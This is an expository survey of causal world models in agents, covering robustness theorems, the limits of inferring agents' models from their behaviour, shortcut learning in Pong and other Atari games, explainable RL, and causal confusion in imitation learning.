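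Theorem 3 is the converse. If every probability in an approximate causal model is within ε of the truth, the regret of an agent that plans with the model grows in proportion to ε. In the guessing game, an agent that takes p to be 0.75 when it is really 0.8 switches at q = 0.333 instead of 0.375, and loses at most 0.067 per guess. If it takes p to be 0.7, it loses at most 0.14. The agent can also use the same causal model to make good decisions for any other utility that depends on these variables.

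Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables joined by an arrow in a random direction. The simulated agent took the better decision unless both satisfied the regret bound, in which case it picked one at random. The bound was a percentage of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift. At 30%, the procedure still found the right direction of the arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. So the procedure works well even with a fairly loose regret bound, at least on graphs this small. The experiment used no trained network, and the observer could impose any shift.

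### When the training data leave the causal model open

The theorems also limit what training can achieve. If a training method guaranteed low regret across all these shifts, one could use it to train an agent on the available data, query the agent about shifts, and reconstruct an approximate causal model from its responses. So no such method can exist if the data and the method's assumptions are not enough to identify the causal model even approximately. The research group Causal Incentives (2024) states in its slides that generalising is impossible if the causal model is impossible to learn.

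Suppose the agent learned from a log of X and Z recorded without interventions. In the true model, Z equals 1 with probability 2/3, and X then equals 1 with probability 0.9 if Z is 1 and 0.6 if Z is 0. But a model with the opposite arrow, from X to Z, fits the log equally well. In that model, X equals 1 with probability 0.8, and Z equals 1 with probability 0.75 if X is 1 and 1/3 if X is 0.

Suppose someone fixes Z at 0 and also sets X to 0 with probability 0.25. If Z affects X, then X equals 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and guessing 0 is better by 0.1. If X affects Z, that probability is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and guessing 1 is better by 0.2. The safest rule is to guess 1 two thirds of the time, which has a regret of 0.067 in either case. No method that learns from this log can guarantee a lower regret, however long the log is.

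A method may also do well by luck, or because its built-in biases suit the environment. Further assumptions, such as restrictions on the form of the equations, can also determine the causal direction. Incomplete experiments can provide evidence too. If X changes in a new domain and the readings of Z change with it, that is evidence that X affects Z, even if nobody records X there. Richens and Everitt make the same point about classifiers. When labels cause features, a shift in the labels changes the distribution of the features, so the causal direction can in principle be inferred from unlabelled examples in the new domain.

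The impossibility also depends on how many shifts the guarantee must cover. The theorems require robustness to interventions on every chance variable, including hidden ones. The predictors that did well on tabular data with all their features were tested on only one held-out domain per task, so their success does not contradict the theorems. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal a causal model, but a less complete one.

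### What the agent is assumed to know about the shift

An agent that cannot see X and isn't told about a shift has no reason to switch its guess at any q. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is told what the shift is. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, and the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is logically correct, but in practice an agent often has to infer the shift from its observations, and if it infers wrongly, it can fail even with a perfect causal model.

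*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) starts from a causal model and represents each possible shift as an intervention on it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts over time and sees only part of the state.) The agent keeps probabilities for which state and which domain it is in, and updates both together.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses this kind of robustness to define competence, calling an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every shift. In one example, an agent receives a report of no wind, but the wind measurements have shifted. A robustly capable agent stops relying on the report and answers from its other measurements or from how common wind is. The definition is convenient for proofs, but the requirement is extreme, and good performance on a range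 of benchmarks does not show that a system meets it.

The theorems assume that the agent has a good response to every intervention, which is a very strong premise. But these responses are only choices in pursuit of one goal, and it is not obvious in advance that they determine how hidden variables affect one another. The theorems therefore seem to prove more than they assume, though one could object that such an agent is already a causal model.

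### Equivalent information, unknown mechanism

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can calculate anything they could calculate from the causal model. This claim is about the agent's behaviour and leaves open how the agent produces its choices.

For the guessing game, a programmer could write a table that lists the better guess for each setting of Z and each value of q, in steps of 0.001. An observer could recover the numbers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 to good accuracy by finding where the better guess switches. But no entry stores a probability or an arrow, and an agent that looks up its guesses in the table performs no causal reasoning. If the reward changed to guessing Z, the agent could not use the table directly, although an observer could extract the causal model from it and plan a new policy.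 Getting from robustness in one task to competence in others therefore requires something that can extract the model and plan with it, and the theorems do not show that the agent itself can do this.

Evidence about the mechanism has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the experimenters altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is much better evidence that the network uses a model of the board than good predictions alone would be, though Othello is a small and fully specified world.

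A network can also match the robustness of an explicit causal model without having the graph built in. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned environment models that are constrained by the correct causal graph with models that are not. With matched training data and full observation, both had the same error outside the training distribution. The graph helped when the models had access to only part of the environment, and when the layout changed. An explicit graph thus seems most valuable where the data are incomplete.

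### Agents that change their environment

The original theorems exclude agents that affect the world they act in, as most agents do. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (2026), Ceriscioli writes that this exclusion "significantly restricts" the results to a very limited set of decision tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan had already removed the exclusion in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), which proves that a robust agent's optimal policies still reveal the causal model when its actions change the environment.

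*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same pair, sets out the procedure. In its example, the agent's decision D affects a variable B, which may affect a variable A, and the agent earns 1 if D equals A. Fixing B cuts the path through which the decision could influence A, so the switch-point method works again. The observer fixes B at 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A to 1. The agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, which means that A equals 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0. When B is 1, that probability is 0.1, and the difference shows that there is an arrow from B to A. The procedure also extends to POMDPs by treating two successive time steps as one graph.

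The workshop version needs further assumptions to achieve this generality. The observer must already know which variables the action directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. The procedure then recovers the rest of the environment, but the immediate effects of the agent's actions, which it takes as given, are often what one would most like to check. It also requires optimal policies, leaving bounded regret for later work, and its worst-case complexity roughly quadruples with each added binary variable. Ceriscioli still lists scalable algorithms and the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as goals in his 2026 paper.

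*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal and keeps the environment fixed. A world model is an agent's learned model of how its environment responds to actions. Here, it consists of the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible on any of these goals.

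To extract a probability P, an observer gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose, for example, that it can succeed either by getting a certain outcome at most k times in many attempts or by getting it more than k times. Which option it pursues shows which it treats as more likely, and the value of k at which it changes over gives an estimate of P. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

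√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as an optimal one, the bound is 0.1 at n = 101 and 0.01 at n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals, except where events are rare. If P is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such an event. In experiments, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they strongly violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

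If the agent optimises only the immediate result of its next action, its policy contains no information about the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract them. Their world model also contains less than the causal model in the 2024 theorems. It predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, but it does not break the state down into variables that affect one another, so it need not predict what happens when something else intervenes on one of those variables.

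### Watching an agent only in its training environment

In all these results, the observer can test the agent under new shifts or goals. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system may have seen it act in only one environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn from this. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. Like the earlier theorems, these assumptions are not claims about the agent's internal workings.

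Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood pressure variable Z equals 1 in 40% of patients, all of whom recover under treatment 1 and half under treatment 0. Someone then considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everybody. The remaining 60% of patients never had Z = 1 in training, so the data do not show how they would respond. Across all the new patients, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% under treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% under treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on all the training data. In one, treatment 1 cures 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

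An observer can predict the agent's choices better when the training data contain many cases like the new ones. If 90% of patients had Z = 1, with the same recovery rates among them, treatment 1 would cure at least 90% of the new patients and treatment 0 at most 55%. The observer could then be sure the system would not choose treatment 0. Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent's past behaviour does not rule out any decision if the agent learns only that the mechanism behind Z has changed, and not how.

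Behaviour reveals even less about an agent's counterfactual beliefs. Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models recovered from agents could support formal definitions of harm and fairness. But many such definitions depend on how the same person would have fared under a different decision or as a member of a different group, and the effects of interventions are not enough to determine this. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour in its training environment can be used to bound how much harm it expects its decisions to cause. However, this behaviour can neither rule out that the agent's model is perfectly fair, meaning that a person's group would have made no difference, nor establish that the model is even close to fair.

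## Explaining decisions with a causal model: the case of Pong

Someone who cannot test an agent under many shifts may instead ask why it made a particular choice. For a neural network, a common answer is an importance map, a heat map that shades the parts of the input that most affect the output. A causal model can also trace the chain of effects from an action to the reward and answer questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This explanation can be wrong if the causal model is wrong, and it can also mislead if the agent based its choice on something other than what the explanation describes. Both problems have come up in the video game Pong.

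### Chains from action to reward

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain an agent's choices with an "action influence model", a causal graph in which each arrow is labelled with an action. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. The agent builds supply depots and barracks, trains units, and earns reward by destroying enemy units and buildings. A person draws the graph. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it, and regression fits these equations to the agent's recorded experience during training. For instance, the number of units depends on depots and barracks only when the agent trains units.

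To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program

1. starts at the variable that the action changes directly, the number of depots;
2. follows the arrows through the number of units to the rewards, destroyed units and destroyed buildings;
3. reports the first variable, the rewards and the variables just before the rewards, and leaves out anything in between, since a full chain through a large graph would overwhelm the reader.

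To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program also traces the chain for barracks. It uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which building barracks would be the right choice, and reports only what differs from the actual state. In one example, the agent has one depot and the simulated state has three. The program explains that the agent prefers to build a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

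Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask why and why-not questions. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. The average score was 10.90 with causal explanations, 10.20 with more detailed causal explanations, 8.97 with explanations that only named a variable the action was likely to increase, and 8.53 with no explanations. The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both baselines, but the detailed ones did not. The simpler explanations' gain over no explanation amounts to about one more correct prediction in eight. None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust.

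However, the agent in this study learned its policy without the graph or any other model of the game. The explanation therefore describes how an action can lead to reward, but the agent may have chosen the action for another reason. If it built depots in response to some irrelevant detail on the screen, the program would produce the same explanation. As a check, Madumal and colleagues used the fitted equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were correct up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% in a walking task with continuous actions. Even high accuracy would not rule out a shortcut, because an agent that relies on one also acts sensibly in training.

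Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, bring the explanation closer to the agent. Their method learns the graph from data and uses one model both to train the agent and to explain it:

1. For each current variable (including the action) and each variable at the next time step, a statistical test checks whether the two are still dependent once all the other current variables are known. If they are, the graph gets an arrow, which always points forward in time.
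2. For each next-step variable, a neural network learns to predict it from its parents. The network assigns each parent a weight that depends on the action, and the program ignores parents whose weight falls below a threshold.
3. To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely next steps under the agent's policy and marks every path from the current state to the rewards. On the first step, it leaves out variables that the action does not affect. It can do the same for an action the agent did not take.

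Because the agent learns from this model, the explanation describes something that shaped its policy. But the policy can still pick up correlations among the variables. The test in the first step also requires variables that change independently, and two of the most important variables in Pong hardly change separately.

### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. The score is the difference in points, so it runs from −21 to 21. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore infer the ball's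 vertical position from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be easier to follow than the ball, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

The position of the opponent's paddle is an effect of the ball's position, so it resembles X2, the effect in the earlier example. It is a very precise signal of where the ball is until something changes how the opponent moves.

Delfosse and colleagues trained a standard deep network that scored 16.4 on average, against 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play. Importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the network's score fell to the level of random play, although the ball and the agent's own paddle were still visible.

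The network may well have responded to all three objects, as the importance map indicated. But a good player also watches the opponent's paddle to aim away from it, so an agent that uses that paddle to aim could produce the same map as one that uses it to find the ball. Telling the two agents apart requires knowing what the network does with each object.

### Agents built on named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues found the error with agents whose decisions a person can read. They call them Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model through which all information must pass in the form of quantities with names that people understand. In SCoBots there are two such stages before the choice of action:

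1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. In the experiments an existing tool supplied this list, so the results do not show how the agents would cope with detection errors.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from the list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these quantities, and a further program converts it into a decision tree.

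For any moment in a game, one can then read off the comparisons that led to the action. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the path through the tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball. This led Delfosse and colleagues to examine how the opponent moves. These agents also dropped to the level of random play when the opponent was hidden, so using named concepts had made the shortcut visible but had not prevented it.

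Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent without it fixed the problem. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the one that could see the opponent, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. Agents given an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either. But extra rewards can introduce new errors. In the skiing game, an agent rewarded for approaching the flags stopped between them, so Delfosse and colleagues had to add another reward for speed.

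A decision tree shows which quantities a policy uses, but not the causal relations between them. People learned that the opponent follows the ball by studying the game. That was easy in Pong, but in a less familiar environment a person could read a similar tree and notice nothing wrong. Deleting a concept is also a crude repair, since an agent that cannot see its opponent cannot aim away from it. In ordinary Pong the deletion did not measurably reduce performance, perhaps because the ball's position already indicates where the opponent is.

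### Agents on easier games

The failure with a hidden opponent has another possible explanation. A screen with one paddle missing looks unlike anything in training, so a network might play badly on it even if it had learned to watch the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by leaving the opponent visible and changing only how it moved.

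The source code of the old Atari games is not public, so researchers changed the games by overwriting values in memory while a game was running. In Pong, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this value shows that the ball is moving toward the agent, their program resets the opponent's vertical position to what it was a moment before, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball. This should not make the game harder, so if an agent does worse, added difficulty should not be the reason.

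The table gives the scores of six standard deep reinforcement learning agents, each named after its algorithm, and of a version of PPO that receives only the outlines of objects as input. It also gives the scores of the people who played the same two versions of the game.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
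| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object outlines | 19 | 12 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Five of the six standard agents went from winning to losing badly, but IMPALA lost only three points. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects data and updates its policy may explain this, but IMPALA also has a different network, and the experiment does not separate these factors.

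Pong was one of 17 games in the study, which tested agents on about 30 variations. Every algorithm did worse on the variations overall. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In that variation, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 and DQN's from 27 to 0, while people's scores doubled from 18 to 36. The agents had nothing left to avoid, so they had evidently learned to time their moves by the traffic rather than to go forward when the way was clear.

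An agent's score can drop when a game is changed even if the agent did not rely on a spurious correlation. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent had correctly learned that punching monkeys produces reward. Its failure shows that the reward did not match the purpose of the game, and that the agent had never learned to climb without the monkeys there.

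The human comparison covers 128 people and 15 of the games, with one variation per game. People did better on 13 of the variations, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. This supports the claim that most of the changes made the games easier. It is weaker evidence that people adapt better than agents, because everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during their 15 minutes on it, while the agents could not learn from it. The people were also beginners, and in Pong their average of −12 on the easier version was only slightly better than the scores of the agents whose performance had collapsed.

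Blüml and colleagues also tested giving agents objects instead of raw pixels, which clearly helped with changes in appearance. Turning the player's boxer red in Boxing cut the score of pixel-based PPO from 99 to −1, while the version with object outlines stayed at 96. Object outlines also helped in Pong, as the table shows, but the agent that used them had trained for only a fifth as many frames, so the input was not the only difference.

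Object-based agents still lost much of their score under most changes to the rules or the course of play. With the cars stopped in Freeway, the version with object outlines fell from 33 to 0. When the two boxers switched positions in Boxing, it fell from 96 to −65, while the pixel-based version still scored 57. SCoBots held up better than the other object-based agents, losing less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. An object-based input removes irrelevant colours and backgrounds, but it still contains both the ball and the opponent's paddle, which still move together in training.

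### COMET: a readable model with the wrong equation

An agent could avoid the shortcut if it knew how the game works, including that the opponent reacts to the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, try to extract this knowledge automatically with a program called COMET. It uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, and has access to the game's memory:

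1. It records a game, saving both the screen and the contents of memory at each step, and detects the objects on the screen.
2. It looks for the memory cell behind each property of an object. For example, it might find that the ball's height on the screen equals the value of one cell minus 14.
3. For each such cell, it searches for a formula that gives the next value, and for the condition under which the value changes. The cell for the ball's height, for instance, increases at each step by the value of another cell.
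4. It adds any new cells in these formulas to its list and repeats the third step until none are left.
5. A language model labels the cells from the formulas. It correctly recognised the cell added to the ball's height as the ball's vertical speed.

From a single game of Pong, about 8,000 steps long, COMET found the correct cells for all the objects and for the ball's speed in both directions, but it got the movement of the opponent's paddle wrong. (One sentence in the paper attributes the error to the player's paddle, but the explanation that follows and the proposed test are about the opponent's, and the paper gives a separate, correct rule for the player's.) In the real game, the opponent's paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. In COMET's version, it moves at the ball's vertical speed. The two speeds are almost always the same because the opponent stays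 close to the ball. The regression is biased toward simpler formulas, and copying a speed is simpler than comparing two positions.

The agents had used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. COMET instead predicted the paddle from the ball, which is the correct causal direction because the opponent responds to the ball. However, its causal graph has a direct arrow from the ball's speed to the paddle, even though speed affects the paddle through the ball's position.

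Dillies and colleagues propose to expose the mistake by setting the ball's speed from outside. Suppose a tester sets the ball's vertical speed to zero when it is well above the opponent's paddle. According to COMET's equation, the paddle should stop at once. In the real game, it keeps moving up until it is level with the ball. Recording more ordinary games would add little evidence, because the opponent rarely lets the ball get that far away. The tester also has to look at the paddle's immediate response. A later reaction would not show which equation is right, because changing the ball's speed soon changes its position, which alters the paddle's movement under the true rule too.

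COMET made a similar mistake in Freeway, where it included a memory cell in the rule for the cars' movement. The cell holds −1 during play and changes to 0 only when the game ends and the cars stop, so the rule fits everything in the recorded game. But when Dillies and colleagues changed the cell by hand, the cars kept moving at the same speed. COMET does not yet make such interventions itself, but Dillies and colleagues plan to add them. They also suggest using a language model's general knowledge to choose between candidate rules.

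These errors occurred under unusually good conditions. COMET could read the game's entire memory, so no relevant variable was hidden from it, whereas a system that sees only the screen would miss many. Its equation for the paddle is short and easy to understand, and someone who had watched a few games would probably accept it. The language model's labels are not an independent check, because they are based on the same equations. People can see exactly what they would have to test by reading the model, but they can't confirm that it is correct that way.

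How much a wrong equation matters depends on what the agent uses it for. COMET's equations for the ball in flight are correct, so an agent that planned with the model could still work out how to return the ball if the opponent stopped moving. But it would mispredict where the opponent will be, and so choose the wrong place to aim.

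## Learning from demonstrations: effects of an action mistaken for its causes

The Pong agents learned by playing for reward, whereas in imitation learning an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action Aᵗ at time t from the observation Xᵗ, and the agent then takes the predicted action. This method requires no reward function or trial and error, but the recordings don't show why the expert chose each action.

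In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from images of the windscreen and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. This is an example of causal confusion, in which an imitating agent mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause.

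Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames in every 200 frames of video, all in one stretch, and the light in each frame shows whether she was braking in the frame before. A network that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong on two frames in 200, when braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99% accurate. On the road it never brakes, because the light only comes on after the car has started braking. A network that brakes when it detects pedestrians and is wrong on 3% of frames is less accurate on the recordings, but it would be a far safer driver.

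### How the past confounds the present

De Haan and colleagues explain the error with a causal graph that has separate nodes for each time step. The previous observation and action, Xᵗ⁻¹ and Aᵗ⁻¹, affect every part of the present observation Xᵗ. Some parts of Xᵗ affect the expert's action Aᵗ, and the others, the nuisance variables, do not. For the car, the relevant path is

light now ← braking a moment ago ← pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → braking now.

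The previous state and action therefore confound the relationship between the light and the present braking. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, but switching it on by hand would not make the expert brake.

A predictor of diabetes or income may be used in a new domain that resembles the old one, but an imitator creates a shift simply by acting. Its actions replace the expert's, so the light now shows what the imitator did and no longer carries information about what the expert saw. This happens even if the road, weather and traffic are exactly as they were in training. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because the expert is driving in those too.

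Covering the dashboard is easy, but past actions leave traces in many places. An agent that has a memory or sees several recent frames can often infer what the expert just did and repeat it. Later researchers call this the copycat problem. It is worst when the expert's actions change slowly, because the last action then nearly always matches the expert's next one.

### More information, worse performance

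De Haan and colleagues tested this by giving imitators the previous action as an extra input. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action. The demonstrations came from agents that had learned by reinforcement learning. They used MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen.

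All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The reward of networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the networks that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when they played, so someone choosing between the two by the usual validation test would have picked the worse player.

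The extra input was artificial, so de Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the realistic driving scenes of the video game GTA V. Two networks of the same design received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
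| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. A network that repeats past actions would be expected to produce this pattern, and ordinary overfitting would not explain the better predictions on held-out data. But nobody checked how the network used the history. Once an imitator makes a few mistakes, its recent path looks unlike any in the demonstrations, which could cause errors even in a network that had used the history sensibly. The collision counts also vary a lot, with a reported spread of 5.72 around the 6.49.

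### Searching for the right inputs

If the trouble comes from inputs that the expert ignored, the learner has to identify them. Standard statistical tests on the recordings do not help much. In MountainCar, all three inputs were strongly related to the expert's action. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and the previous action shared 0.654. A test based on the causal graph would check which inputs still carry information about the action once the previous state and action are known. By that measure, the causes shared only 0.013 and 0.019 bits with the action and the previous action shared 0.027, so all three would be ruled out. The two causes, the car's position and speed, follow exactly from its previous state and action, so they add no information once those are known. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes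 from the causal graph.

De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions, in two stages. First, they train a single network to imitate the expert under every possible choice of inputs. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, one for each input. For each training example they draw a mask at random, set the inputs marked 0 to zero, and minimise

E_G[ loss( f(X ⊙ G, G), A ) ],

where X ⊙ G is the masked observation. The network f also receives the mask itself, so it can tell a missing input from one that happens to be zero. After training, each mask gives a different policy, and there are 2ⁿ of them.

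The second stage searches for the best mask, in one of two ways:

- **Running the policies.** The agent plays an episode with a sampled mask and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the next mask is more likely to include inputs with high estimates.
- **Asking the expert.** The agent collects situations in which the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do in them. It then favours masks whose policies agree with the answers.

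The regression makes the search feasible because it estimates only one weight per input. The 30 inputs used for Pong give about a billion possible masks, and the 50 used for UpNDown give about 10¹⁵. However, the regression assumes that each input contributes separately, which is wrong if two inputs are useful only together.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct mask, and running the policies for tens of episodes brought the reward close to that of imitators that had never seen the previous action. In the Atari games, the search matched imitators of that kind in Pong and UpNDown and did better than the confused imitators in Enduro. The mask for Pong removed the number in the corner and kept the ball and paddles. Random masking without a search, which others had proposed for driving, did clearly worse on MountainCar and Hopper.

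The standard remedy for an imitator's drift away from the expert is DAgger, which lets the imitator act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retrains it on the answers. De Haan and colleagues' method earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. However, asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

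Running the policies worked better, but it requires a reward signal, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. It also requires letting bad policies act, and in a real car, a search over masks would include some that brake only when the light is on.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose where each demonstration starts, so they need neither the reward nor the questions. If the experimenter places the car and the pedestrian at random, the image of the pedestrian in the first frame depends on the pedestrian's position, but the light does not yet, because nobody has reacted. Their algorithm keeps an input only if some variable of the starting state is statistically related both to that input in the first frame and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. They prove that, under their assumptions and with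 unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm never removes an input that the expert uses.

They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on moving a two-jointed arm to a target, again with the previous action displayed in a corner of the image. It did much better than plain cloning and approached the performance of an imitator that saw images with that corner covered by hand, although a gap remained on the arm task. The method needs a record of both the images and the true state variables, and an expert willing to start from arbitrary states.

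### When the inputs are mixed together

A mask can separate causes from nuisance variables only if no single input contains both. Pixels do not meet this condition, so both groups first compress each image with an autoencoder, a network trained to summarise images in a few numbers that each capture a separate feature. De Haan and colleagues showed that this separation matters by mixing MountainCar's three inputs through a random rotation, which lowered the reward from −140 to −165 after 20 questions to the expert and from −137 to −145 after 30 trial episodes.

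*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separated features are unnecessary and applies the same search to a modern robot policy. Its method, Causal-ACT, masks the image features inside a transformer with about 84 million parameters, which controls two simulated robot arms. One arm has to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test.

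| Training method | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 23% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with the mask found by search | 82% |
| Demonstrations with exactly six cubes, varying in colour and position | 34% |
| Demonstrations with one to six cubes, equally often | 91% |

With the extra cubes still present, ordinary imitation succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%. As in the simplified Atari games, removing things that should not matter broke a policy that had looked competent.

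It is less clear that the search found the causes of the expert's actions. The image has 153,600 features, and no practical number of trial episodes can test them individually. About two fifths of the improvement over ordinary imitation came from using a random mask, without any search. Chen and colleagues prove that a well-defined function from the true causes to the action exists even when features influence one another, but this does not help a mask separate the red cube from the others if one feature responds to both. The search also used rewards from trial episodes, which ordinary imitation did not have. Varying the number of cubes in the demonstrations worked best, but someone has to guess in advance what will vary and record new demonstrations.

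### Having the expert point out what matters

An expert can also supply the missing information while demonstrating. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where people look as they play or drive. From these recordings they make a map for each frame, with bright spots where the person looked just before, during and just after it. Training then minimises

cloning error + λ × (difference between the gaze map and the network's activation map),

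where the activation map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest responses in the network. The number λ sets how much the gaze counts. The agent does not need gaze data after training.

The paper's dataset covers 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. With the previous action displayed on the screen, the paper's method improved on cloning by 27.1% on average, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier method that used gaze. Combining the two methods raised the improvement to 32.7%. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares its improvement over cloning with the improvements of other methods, so it does not mean that scores nearly tripled. Without the displayed action, the method still improved on cloning by 13.0%, so part of the benefit does not depend on that shortcut.

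The gaze data repaired more of the damage in some games than in others. In Q\*bert, displaying the previous action cut the cloned agent's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and training with gaze raised it to 5,840. In Seaquest, the score fell from 506 to 406, and gaze raised it to 568, above the original. In the driving simulator CARLA, the improvement over cloning was 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on new ones, based on one trained model per method.

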